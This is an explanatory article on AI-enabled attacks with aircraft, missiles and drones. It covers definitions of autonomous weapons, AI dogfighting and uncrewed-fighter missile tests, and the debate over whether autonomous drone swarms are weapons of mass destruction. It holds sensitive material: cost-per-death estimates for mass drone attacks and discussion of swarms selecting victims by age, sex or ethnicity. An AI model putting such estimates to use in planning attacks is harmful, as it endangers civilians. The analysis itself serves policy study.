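# AI-enabled attacks with aircraft, missiles and bombs

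## What AI control of a weapon means and how damage is measured

An AI-enabled attack uses ordinary weapons (aircraft, missiles, bombs or armed drones), but software does part of the work that a pilot, gunner or planner used to do. The software adds no explosive power, but it could let the same stock of weapons destroy more by steering them, picking their targets or helping a headquarters decide where to send them. How much more is disputed. Some campaigners and researchers hold that autonomy turns cheap drones into something close to a weapon of mass destruction. Sceptics answer that the scale of the damage depends on explosives, factories and defences, that software changes it only a little, and that better aim may even spare lives. Other writers worry less about the weapons than about who, or what, commands them.

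These people often misunderstand one another because they use the same terms differently. "Autonomous weapon" covers machines that do quite different things, and "catastrophe" may mean a hundred thousand deaths to one writer and ten million to another.

### Who chooses the target

Between launch and explosion, a guided weapon must navigate to an area, find possible targets there, choose one, and attack it. A person or software can do each of these, depending on the weapon. Most of the argument about autonomy is over who or what chooses the target. A cruise missile that follows a stored route to stored coordinates navigates and attacks by itself, but a person chose its target before launch.

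The best-known definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). A weapon system is autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying an object, or a specific group of objects, for attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the last part of the flight.

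Military writers often describe the same distinction in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack; with a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop it. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) roughly matches the first to the semi-autonomous class and the second to what the Department calls operator-supervised weapons. The Department counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they can attack without the supervisor's approval, even though the supervisor can call off the attack.

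The line is hard to draw in practice, partly because an operator may select a group. The Department's examples of a specific target group are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, and its glossary rules out a general class such as one model of tank. So a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is sent against a particular column of tanks, but not if it is sent to look for any tank of that type. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches drones at a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to seek cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the commander or the software selected those targets.

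The Department of Defense's classes are also difficult to apply because they depend on what people intend as well as on what the machine can do. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The Department calls these semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites, an operator must still approve each attack. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, published by the Lieber Institute, points out that some weapons fit several of the definitions, depending on the mode in which they operate. The classification matters because autonomous weapons, apart from some defensive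 and non-lethal systems, need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, while purely semi-autonomous ones do not.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, starts from the same two functions, selecting a target and applying force to it without human intervention. In its description, a person activates the weapon, and sensor readings that match a general target profile, such as the shape or heat of a vehicle, then trigger the strike. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where.

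The two definitions agree on most cases but differ on some homing missiles and on mines. The Department classifies a weapon by what the operator selected and how its forces intend to use it, so homing missiles used by careful crews fall into a middle category. Some of those missiles arguably count as autonomous under the Red Cross definition, which depends on what triggers the strike. The Department's directive excludes mines, although a mine that goes off under a passing vehicle fits the Red Cross definition in a crude way. A count of autonomous weapons based on the Red Cross definition will probably include more weapons, and older ones, than a count based on the Department's.

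Autonomous weapons are not new under either wording. The Israeli Harpy, which could detect and attack radar transmitters on its own from the early 1990s, was arguably an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) cites a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed systems able to engage targets without a human operator. Some governments have used much narrower definitions. According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, the British defence ministry's 2011 definition referred to systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction", which would have excluded the Harpy.

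International forums still have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The American definition is also subject to change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive that contains it and ordered a review every year after that. In *Defining Autonomy*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for a broader definition that would count the software linking sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) summarises their argument as being that programs that assign targets and sequence fire across hundreds of platforms already select and engage targets in a functional sense, whatever each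 munition can do.

That is a serious objection to any definition that covers only the munition. An estimate of damage can still start from the functional definition, in which an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Software used earlier in the targeting process can be named separately.

### Terminal guidance, swarms, mass launches and decision support

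News reports tend to put several different things under the heading of AI weapons.

Terminal guidance is automatic steering in the last part of the flight, usually towards a target that a person has chosen. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American one-way attack drone (an uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself in hitting its target), used terminal guidance. Just Security reports that operators flew the drone until its final dive, when software took control, and that it could keep pursuing the target a person had selected even if the data link failed.

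A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. In an American experiment, planes released 103 small Perdix drones, which made collective decisions, adapted their formation and showed what Maas and colleagues call "self-healing" behaviour. A swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon system, because the drones could coordinate their own flight while a person picks every target.

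A mass launch is many weapons sent at about the same time. If a hundred drones take off within an hour and each follows its own stored route to its own stored coordinates, no drone reacts to any other and the attack needs no AI. The damage from such a raid is therefore evidence about the effect of using many weapons, but hardly any evidence about the effect of autonomy.

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced AI tools for battle management and targeting, and an official insisted that its AI does not itself select or strike targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, also described a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon had approved in April without public notice. The revised doctrine anticipates a shift from systems in which a human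 initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such a change would move the person from in the loop to on the loop without any modification to the missile, which partly supports Bondar and Mande's complaint.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Claims about the danger of such weapons often use two labels. The first, "weapon of mass destruction", classifies weapons by type. In United Nations usage it means nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and others of comparable destructive effect. The class includes a chemical weapon that kills nobody but excludes an artillery barrage that kills thousands. Drone swarms are not one of the named types, so the argument for including them has to be that their destructive effect is comparable.

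"Global catastrophic risk" is defined by the amount of harm, but people who use the term disagree on how much harm is enough. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković gave two early and influential figures, which Maas and colleagues quote. A catastrophe that caused 10,000 deaths, such as a major earthquake, might not qualify, but one that caused 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would, even if some region of the world escaped unharmed.

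For many of the risks this field studies, the gap hardly matters, since a disaster that kills hundreds of millions meets any threshold. But plausible military AI scenarios fall within it. Maas and colleagues therefore set a working threshold of a million deaths or more, from a single event or several directly linked ones, over minutes to a few years and in several parts of the world. They acknowledge that any such threshold is open to challenge. Under their conditions on time and place, a million deaths in a single city would not qualify, but a long war made up of many smaller strikes could.

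Two attacks in 1945, made without AI, give a sense of the scale of these numbers. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 140,000 people, according to Maas and colleagues. Five months earlier, on the night of 9 to 10 March, American bombers attacked Tokyo with incendiary bombs, and the fires killed tens of thousands within hours. Neither attack came near a million deaths, which would take eight attacks with Hiroshima's toll. The attacks didn't need precise aim, because the bomb at Hiroshima destroyed everything around the point where it went off and the fire in Tokyo spread. Autonomous weapons would instead have to reach such totals with many small explosions that each hit a target.

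### A four-factor estimate

A simple product keeps track of where any extra damage would come from:

*expected damage = weapons launched × share that survive defences × share of those that hit × damage per hit*

The following example uses invented numbers to show how damage is counted, not to forecast it. Suppose an attacker launches 100 weapons and defences stop half. If 20% of the remaining 50 hit their targets, there are 10 hits. The total damage is then ten times the damage from one hit, measured in deaths, buildings or money.

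Autonomy can affect some of these factors much more directly than others. The clearest case is the share that hit, which terminal guidance is designed to raise. Raising it from 20% to 40% would double the hits from the same 100 weapons to 20. A share cannot exceed 100%, so in this example perfect aim would multiply the damage by at most five, and perfect survival by at most two. Together they would give 100 hits, a tenfold gain. The maximum gain depends on the starting point. Perfect aim would add only a quarter to the damage from a weapon that already hits four times in five, so estimating the gain from AI requires knowing hit rates in war without it.

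The number of weapons launched has no such ceiling. Software may raise it where trained pilots are the limiting factor. Anduril, for example, advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". Where factories or money limit the number, a better autopilot does not raise it. Damage per hit depends mostly on the explosive. Autonomy affects it only through the choice of target, which decision-support systems can also influence.

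If each hit killed one person, reaching the threshold of a million deaths would take ten million launches at the rates in the example. Even if every weapon survived and hit its target, it would take a million launches. A global catastrophe from small autonomous weapons would therefore require either enormous numbers of them or far more than one death per hit.

The product is a crude estimate. Its factors are not independent, because defenders adapt and because a defence that can stop half of a hundred weapons may stop nearly all of ten and very few of ten thousand. The product can also count the same damage twice when two weapons hit the same building. It leaves out deaths caused by misses, such as when a missile falls short of a depot and lands on a block of flats. Better aim can therefore increase damage to the intended target while reducing the total number of people killed, which is part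 of what the sceptics mean.

The estimate also covers only what happens from launch onward. It excludes how likely a launch is, who orders it, and whether automated systems on two sides could trigger each other faster than people can intervene (a "flash war"). Those questions matter most to people whose main concern is command.

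## What AI does today in aircraft, missiles and bombs

In public trials, AI has advanced furthest in flying aircraft. Software has flown a fighter jet in close combat manoeuvres. Uncrewed jets have also fired missiles, but in the American and Australian firings a person ordered or approved the shot. Some missiles have picked their own targets for decades, using sensors and rules much simpler than what people now call AI.

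### AI pilots in simulated and real dogfights

In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental research for the Pentagon, held the final of a contest between AI pilots. Eight teams had each spent less than a year teaching a program to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in a dogfight, where pilots fight close enough to see each other. The winning program, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, then won all five fights against a human F-16 pilot in a virtual-reality simulator. The pilot had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) attributes the program's wins to aggressive and precise manoeuvres that the pilot couldn't match.

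The conditions favoured the program, though. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) pointed out that the AI entrants had perfect information about the state of the fight, which the organisers could only partly reproduce for the pilot. In a real aircraft, the pilot or the software has to work out where the enemy is from imperfect sensors. Defense News (2024) reported that the programs had also not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, spoke of a "limited environment". The contest is good evidence that software can learn the manoeuvring part of air combat when it has exact data on both aircraft, but it did not test whether software can find an enemy or tell one from a friend, because the simulation had only one opponent, in a known position.

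DARPA and the US Air Force next put AI pilots into a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test such software. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI, but they never had to during the dogfights.

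Officials withheld the win-loss record on national security grounds and said only that the AI had "performed well", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme for DARPA, said the purpose was to show that they could test such software safely in air combat. The flights support that claim, but outsiders can't tell from them whether the AI fights better than a person. The 5–0 result from the simulator therefore remains the only published score.

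Hefron also acknowledged that gaps remained between simulated and real tests. Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force's test pilot school, said that some of the AI's behaviour differed from what the team had expected. He also said that no procedure existed for certifying an aircraft flown by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Engineers can inspect a conventional autopilot's rules one by one, but software that has learned from examples or practice has no such list, and its makers often can't explain why it made a particular turn.

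### Uncrewed fighters that fire on orders

The X-62A work contributed to the American programme for collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. A pilot or operator gives them orders, and software does much of the flying. Between November 2025 and November 2026, aircraft of this kind fired air-to-air missiles in tests in Turkey, Australia and the United States.

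Of these tests, the Australian one has the fullest public account of who did what. It took place on 8 December 2025, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, and involved an uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a crewed F/A-18F fighter and a crewed E-7A radar aircraft. Boeing (2025), which makes the MQ-28, describes the sequence. After take-off, an operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28. The F/A-18F identified and tracked the target, a jet-powered drone, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 then adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, which destroyed the target. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) quotes an officer as saying that the team went from the idea to the shot in nine months.

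Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement". Under the Pentagon's definition it was at most semi-autonomous, since a crewed aircraft found the target and an operator approved the attack. Software flew the MQ-28 and moved it into position. That is a real achievement, but Boeing's wording makes it easy to confuse with choosing whom to attack.

Turkey's Kizilelma had destroyed a jet-powered target nine days earlier, on 29 November, off the coast at Sinop. Its own radar marked the target for the missile, according to the manufacturer's announcement, Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025). TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* raises the possibility that an optical sensor acquired the target instead. In either case, the Kizilelma seems to have relied less on other aircraft than the MQ-28 did. But an aircraft that can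 track a target with its own sensors may still wait for a person's order to attack.

Baykar also called the Kizilelma the first and only platform in the world to have demonstrated air-to-air combat capability, but an American MQ-9 Reaper, an older and slower type of drone, had shot down a target drone in November 2017 (European Security & Defence, 2025). Baykar's narrower claim, about an uncrewed fighter hitting a jet-powered target from beyond visual range, may well be right. In December 2025, two Kizilelma prototypes flew in close formation, controlled by what the company calls swarm algorithms, according to *Türkiye's Bayraktar KIZILELMA hits target in 1st live-fire test with JET-230 missile* (Kabakcı, 2026). The pair would count as a very small swarm if each aircraft adjusted to the other.

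The American firings came later and tested less of the attack. Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert in July 2026, and General Atomics's YFQ-42A fired one there in November. Both aircraft shot at a "digital target", which existed only as data, and the July missile was inert, according to an Air Force spokesperson cited in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026). The firings could show whether the missile separated cleanly and whether the aircraft carried out its orders, but not whether the missile would have hit a real target.

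In *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), an Anduril executive says that in July the company's software took in data on the target's position, an operator then ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that such aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon, but it also quotes General Dale White as saying that they can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

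The two statements are consistent if the operator decides on an attack and the software performs the steps that follow. Who chooses the target then depends on how wide the parameters are. The operator chooses it when the order is to fire at one particular aircraft on a screen, but the software would choose it if the order were to fire at any hostile aircraft in a given block of sky. The aircraft might need little modification to carry out the broader order.

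In an October 2026 test, the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave a YFQ-44A drone broad tactical commands, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat. The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or combat tasks the drone performed, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the pilot's broad commands left the software to decide.

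The Air Force ordered both designs into production in June 2026. Its secretary then spoke of buying more than 150 before the end of the decade (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026). By November the figure was at least 500 by 2032 (Rogoway, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, 2026). Airforce Technology puts the planned fleet at 1,000.

Such a fleet will at first mainly fight other aircraft, Trevithick writes, so most of its effect on ground targets would be indirect. By shooting down enemy fighters, it could help other aircraft and their weapons reach their targets. It could also increase the number of weapons launched if pilots are scarcer than missiles. But some of the new aircraft's advantages don't come from AI. For example, the YFQ-42A fired from an internal weapons bay, which keeps its radar signature small, and a crewed jet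 with the same bay would have the same advantage.

### Missiles and bombs

Missiles and torpedoes could choose targets long before computers could fly dogfights. Maas and colleagues trace "fire and forget" weapons back more than 70 years, to Second World War torpedoes that homed in on sound. Dozens of countries protect their warships with guns that can fire on incoming missiles without a person aiming.

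The Harpy, the Israeli anti-radar drone, works on a similar principle over land. Its crew sends it to an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles there, searches for radar signals that match a stored list and dives on the source of one. The crew chooses the area and the type of target, but the software picks the individual radar. This was feasible in the early 1990s because a working radar gives off a strong signal, unlike that of most other objects on a battlefield.

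Ships are also fairly easy for a sensor to find, since they are large metal objects on a flat surface. They move while a missile is on its way, so many anti-ship missiles switch on a seeker near the end of the flight, search a patch of sea and home in on a ship. Some newer ones also compare the ship with stored data on different types, which lets them pass over one vessel and attack another. Under the Pentagon's rule for homing missiles, the crew counts as having chosen the target if only that ship is likely to be in the seeker's view. If a dozen ships are in view, the missile's software, rather than a person, selects which one to attack.

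The AIM-120 that the uncrewed jets fired also steers itself. It uses its own radar to home in during the last part of its flight, and this works the same way whether a person or a program flew the aircraft that launched it. An AI pilot can launch the missile from a better position and without risking a crew, but it doesn't improve the missile's final aim.

Newer AI mainly lets weapons recognise more kinds of target. A homing torpedo needs a noise and a Harpy needs a radar signal, but a parked lorry or a tank with its engine off may produce neither. To find one in a camera image, a weapon needs software trained on many pictures of such vehicles. Such software could extend automatic target selection from ships and radars to most of what armies use on land. These weapons would then also be used where military vehicles stand among civilian ones, which makes mistakes easier to make and more likely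 to kill bystanders.

Maas and colleagues warn that any AI system is prone to design flaws, unexpected behaviour and deliberate attempts to mislead it, and that new technologies are often too brittle at first to be of much military use. Most combat evidence on how far image recognition has overcome these problems comes from the use of small drones in Ukraine.

The automation in bombs is usually simpler. A guided bomb steers itself as it falls, towards coordinates or a laser spot that a person has chosen. In July 2026, Baykar's Kizilelma drone released guided bombs from its internal bay and scored direct hits (Yıldırım, 2026, *Baykar’s Kizilelma unmanned stealth drone scores direct hits in internal weapons bay*). Kabakcı reports that two weeks earlier it had hit a target at sea with a supersonic missile from more than 120 kilometres away. Both accounts rely on statements from Baykar, and neither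 strike needed software that could choose a target.

If guided bombs normally hit fixed targets, AI can do little to improve their accuracy against them. It could help more against targets that move after the aircraft releases the bomb. Bombs could also exchange data as they fell and divide the targets among themselves, so that fewer of them hit a target another bomb had already destroyed. Such bombs would form a swarm, but a person could still draw up the list of targets.

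### From a few trials to a war

A wartime enemy would study an AI-flown aircraft between flights, whereas a target drone does not and a digital target does only what its programmers planned. After the first losses, an enemy air force would look for habits in the way the AI manoeuvres, situations that its training left out and signals that confuse its sensors. The pilot in the 2020 contest had five fights to learn how the Heron program flew, but an enemy could have months and might recover a crashed aircraft to examine. The Heron result is therefore weak evidence of how the same program would do in a hundredth fight against people who had been preparing for it.

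The 5–0 score in 2020 also doesn't show how large the Heron program's advantage was, because there were only five fights. If the fights were independent tests of the same ability, a program with only a 55% chance of winning each one would still win all five about one time in twenty. By the usual statistical standard, the score rules out an even match but not a narrow advantage. Those who watched said the Heron program won by a wide margin, which is better evidence of its superiority in the simulator than the score.

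Rare failures are even harder to measure. A common statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* uses without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After twenty flawless flights, the true rate could still be about one failure in seven flights. To show that a weapon fails less than once in a thousand uses, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive uses without a failure, under conditions like those of war. Only a handful of air-to-air missile shots from the new uncrewed fighters are publicly known. Rare faults matter for a force that fires thousands of weapons, and automated air defences that had passed their trials have later shot down friendly aircraft.

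Most published accounts come from the companies that build these aircraft or the forces that buy them, so outsiders also see only a selection of the results. Both American designs were due to fly in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, and an Air Force spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the service would "provide limited details" afterwards.

Longer testing would help, but the software keeps changing. Kohler reports that the X-62A team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over its 21 flights, and according to Defense One, the team could switch between versions of an AI pilot in the air. An air force would want to update its software that quickly against an enemy who adapts. But after each substantial change, some of the earlier flights no longer count as tests of the current program, so a force that updates its software faster in a war will know less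 about how often it fails.

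## The view that autonomy makes cheap weapons into weapons of mass destruction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known proponent of the view that autonomy could turn small, cheap weapons into weapons of mass destruction. Others who hold it include Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, co-founders of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, and Zachary Kallenborn, an American security analyst. Rare software failures would matter much less to someone who launched tens of thousands of cheap drones at people than to an air force with a few hundred expensive jets. Russell said in an interview with Crowder (2017) that such a drone would need to be only 90% reliable, "or even 50 percent would be fine".

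Russell first joined the campaign because of a different concern. When Human Rights Watch wrote to ask for his support in February 2013, it warned that robots might attack children playing with toy guns. Russell (2022) came to think this focus on accidents was a strategic mistake. Governments replied that better software would make the weapons more accurate, and he thinks both sides then missed the larger question of how often people would use them, and against whom.

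### From one pilot per drone to one command

The argument starts from the number of people needed to operate a weapon. *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* (Jones, 2021), written for the Future of Life Institute, points out that an army can't double the harm it does just by buying twice as many guns, because it must also recruit twice as many soldiers to fire them. Remotely piloted drones have the same limit. Russell accepted in 2017 that human pilots would do better than software with a few dozen drones. Only someone who wanted to use tens of thousands would have to make them autonomous.

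Software that finds and attacks targets would remove the need for pilots. Russell told Crowder that an attacker could then kill many people without employing many, just as Google serves a billion customers without a billion employees because a program repeats the same steps for each customer.

Proponents of this view argue that if nobody has to fly the drones, only money and production limit how many an attacker can use. In a January 2018 article quoted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and Ariel Conn wrote that a small number of people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers", and called this "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". On this view, a few people could kill as many as a nuclear weapon does. Russell thinks it self-evident that a weapon of mass destruction exists "if someone can type a command, press 'return,' and wipe out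 a million people".

The premise that each weapon needs a pilot holds for drones that have to find people, but not for weapons that follow stored routes. A few operators can already launch large numbers of these at buildings. Autonomy would matter most against people and vehicles whose positions the attacker doesn't know at launch.

The inference that an attacker could use unlimited numbers of drones is weaker. Somebody still has to pay for the drones, build them and bring them within reach of their targets, and defences will stop some of them. Nobody can work out by logic alone how many drones an attacker could use within those limits.

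"A small number of people" could mean only those who give the order, as with a nuclear strike, while thousands of others build and maintain the weapons. That danger comes more from governments than from small groups acting alone. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh, in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, warn of cheap micro-robots that could "anonymously kill thousands", and Jones expects such weapons to reach terrorists through the black market once major powers make them. But Aguirre, in the discussion below his *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), agreed with a sceptic that small states pose a far greater risk than terrorist groups of attacks with more than a thousand casualties.

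Russell and Aguirre think that people would be more willing to use these weapons than nuclear ones, because drones would leave a city's buildings standing for the attacker to take over and could select their victims. In Russell's example, a swarm kills every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group. Aguirre thinks that such selection would ease moral qualms that might otherwise deter the killers. Russell adds that a conflict could grow from ten casualties to a hundred thousand without crossing any recognisable threshold. These arguments concern how likely a large attack is, which the four-factor estimate leaves out.

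When Russell presented the argument to diplomats in Geneva in 2015, he meant to appeal to national self-interest. He was very popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British, who he suspects wanted to keep their military lead. He answers them with the example of biological weapons. In 1966 American scientists warned President Johnson that these would become a cheap means of mass extermination, and three years later President Nixon renounced them, convinced that they would reduce American security. The comparison works only if autonomous drones would also be cheap and deadly enough to threaten a strong country.

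### *Slaughterbots*

By 2017 Russell felt that the campaigners were failing to get their point across, so he wrote a one-page outline for a film. The Future of Life Institute paid for the production, and *Slaughterbots* premiered at a United Nations meeting in Geneva that November. In the film, the head of an arms company shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises faces and kills. The company claims that $25 million worth of these drones could wipe out half a city, as Kallenborn recounts in an article for the Modern War Institute. Unknown attackers then use such drones against the US Congress and university students.

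The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI took its sales pitch for a real one. But the Russian ambassador angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years, and the defence analyst Paul Scharre called the film "very much science fiction" in an article excerpted by CNAS (2017). Russell estimated that a wartime crash programme could produce the drones in less than two years, because engineers already knew how to make all the parts.

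The film illustrates the scenario but isn't evidence that it is feasible. Three years after the premiere, a critic replied to Aguirre's post that nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, which suggested that they were not so easy to make or not so useful. Aguirre answered by pointing to the Kargu, a Turkish drone that Russell also cites. A 2021 UN report says that Kargus "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and Russell takes this to mean that they attacked autonomously. If he is right, software has chosen targets in a war, but the case is hardly evidence about mass killing, because he reports no attack there by thousands of drones.

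### Aguirre's estimate of the cost

Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many others directly with very little support. He argues that with guns, aircraft and tanks, by contrast, deaths rise roughly in proportion to the number of people who take part.

He then estimates what such killing might cost with small anti-personnel drones. If each drone costs $100 and half of them succeed, each death costs $200. He doubles this to allow for delivery, which gives $400 per death and $40 million for 100,000 deaths. That many deaths would take 200,000 drones.

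Each of these numbers rests on an assumption. The $100 is a guess at the price of a drone made in very large numbers with near-future technology. The 50% success rate is the share of drones that both survive defences and hit their targets, and Aguirre doesn't derive it from any trial or war. The estimate also assumes that this rate stays the same however many drones the attacker launches and however the defenders respond. The doubling for delivery is a round allowance. The total assumes that every successful drone kills one person and that no two drones attack the same person.

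The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If one drone in twenty succeeded instead of one in two, the same toll would take two million drones and $400 million. The critic who replied to Aguirre thought that $100 drones could fly only very short distances and that longer-range ones would cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. At $1,000 a drone and a 5% success rate, the attack would cost $4 billion.

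Aguirre compares his figure with the cost of nuclear weapons, which he puts at billions of dollars for development and tens to hundreds of millions for each warhead. He cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton bomb on downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. At $100 million for the warhead, that is $500 per death, close to his $400 for drones. The comparison may slightly favor the warhead, since he includes delivery in the drones' cost but apparently not in the warhead's. It holds only under his assumptions, and if the drones cost $4 billion, they would lose most of their advantage.

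Even the original estimate gives only 100,000 deaths, a tenth of the million that Maas and colleagues require for a global catastrophe. In a reply below the post, someone who appears to be Aguirre writes that in the medium term autonomous weapons would pose a global catastrophic risk mainly by helping to start a nuclear war, unless they could reproduce themselves. A weapon could therefore meet Aguirre's test for mass destruction and still fall far short of causing a global catastrophe.

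### Kallenborn's study of drone swarms

Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for the US Air Force's Air University, argues more narrowly that "armed, fully autonomous drone swarms" are weapons of mass destruction, but that drone swarms in general are not. In such a swarm, the drones carry weapons, move by themselves, choose their own targets and adjust their behaviour by communicating with one another. This excludes mass launches and swarms in which a person approves each attack. Kallenborn includes movement because a mobile weapon can leave the area its owner intended. A gun turret that picks its own targets on the Antarctic sea ice threatens almost nobody, he writes, but if it had wheels it could end up at a research station.

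The US government alone has used 20 definitions of "weapon of mass destruction", so rather than choose one, Kallenborn asks why people treat these weapons as a separate class. He considers the harm they do, moral objections to them, and the unusual ways in which they kill, such as disease or radiation. Drones kill by ordinary means, so his case for including them rests on the harm they do and moral objections to them.

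Kallenborn argues that a swarm can exceed any threshold for mass casualties because its owner can always add more drones. An army can also add more rifles or shells, so the argument again depends on the drones needing few extra people. Kallenborn is more cautious here than Russell. He says the main limit on a swarm's size is the software that coordinates the drones, and he calls writing it a non-trivial challenge.

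Kallenborn's evidence that the numbers can grow easily is weak. In the Modern War Institute article he cites Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 two years later. But he acknowledges in a note to his study that the drones in the light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics followed a stored program and didn't communicate, so they were not a true swarm. The only attack he could find came from Syrian rebels, who sent 13 crude drones, also not a swarm, against two Russian bases in January 2018. Russia said it had stopped them all with no injuries, while a rebel group claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher, and he could confirm neither account.

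Kallenborn's moral argument is that the software can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers. It would have to distinguish a rake from a rifle in rain or shadow, and then judge whether a man with a rifle is a soldier or a farmer. A soldier may also be too sick or badly wounded to be a lawful target. *In Defense of ‘WMD’* also points out that one drone that mistook civilian vehicles for military transports could communicate the error to the whole swarm.

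In the study he limits this judgement to the near term. He also takes seriously the roboticist Ronald Arkin's view that machines may one day distinguish civilians from soldiers better than people do. In his shorter articles he calls the swarms inherently unable to make the distinction, a stronger claim than the study supports.

Aguirre thinks almost the opposite, that such weapons can choose among targets much better than other weapons of mass destruction can, and will improve. Both positions can be partly right, because it is easier to sort people by how they look than to judge whether the law allows an attack on them. Software might pick out men of a certain age and still fail to recognise a surrender. Kallenborn also warns that signs of ethnicity are often visible enough to make the swarms attractive for genocide. If recognition improves, his moral argument for calling the swarms weapons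 of mass destruction will weaken, but the selective killing that Russell and Aguirre fear will become easier.

In his study, Kallenborn concedes that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and are a poor strategic deterrent, because defenders have many ways to stop them. *In Defense of ‘WMD’* says they are unlikely to match a city-destroying nuclear bomb, but places them alongside chemical weapons, some biological weapons and perhaps low-yield nuclear ones. His rough baseline for mass destruction is a swarm of 1,000 drones that each carry a small explosive charge. Even if every drone reached a crowd and killed several people, the toll would be in the thousands, whereas his study puts the toll at Hiroshima between about 90,000 and 146,000.

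### Whether the UN definition covers a swarm

In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Viveros Álvarez applies the UN General Assembly's 1977 definition of weapons of mass destruction to swarms. The definition covers the types of weapon it lists and any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other listed weapons. Kallenborn dates almost identical wording to 1946.

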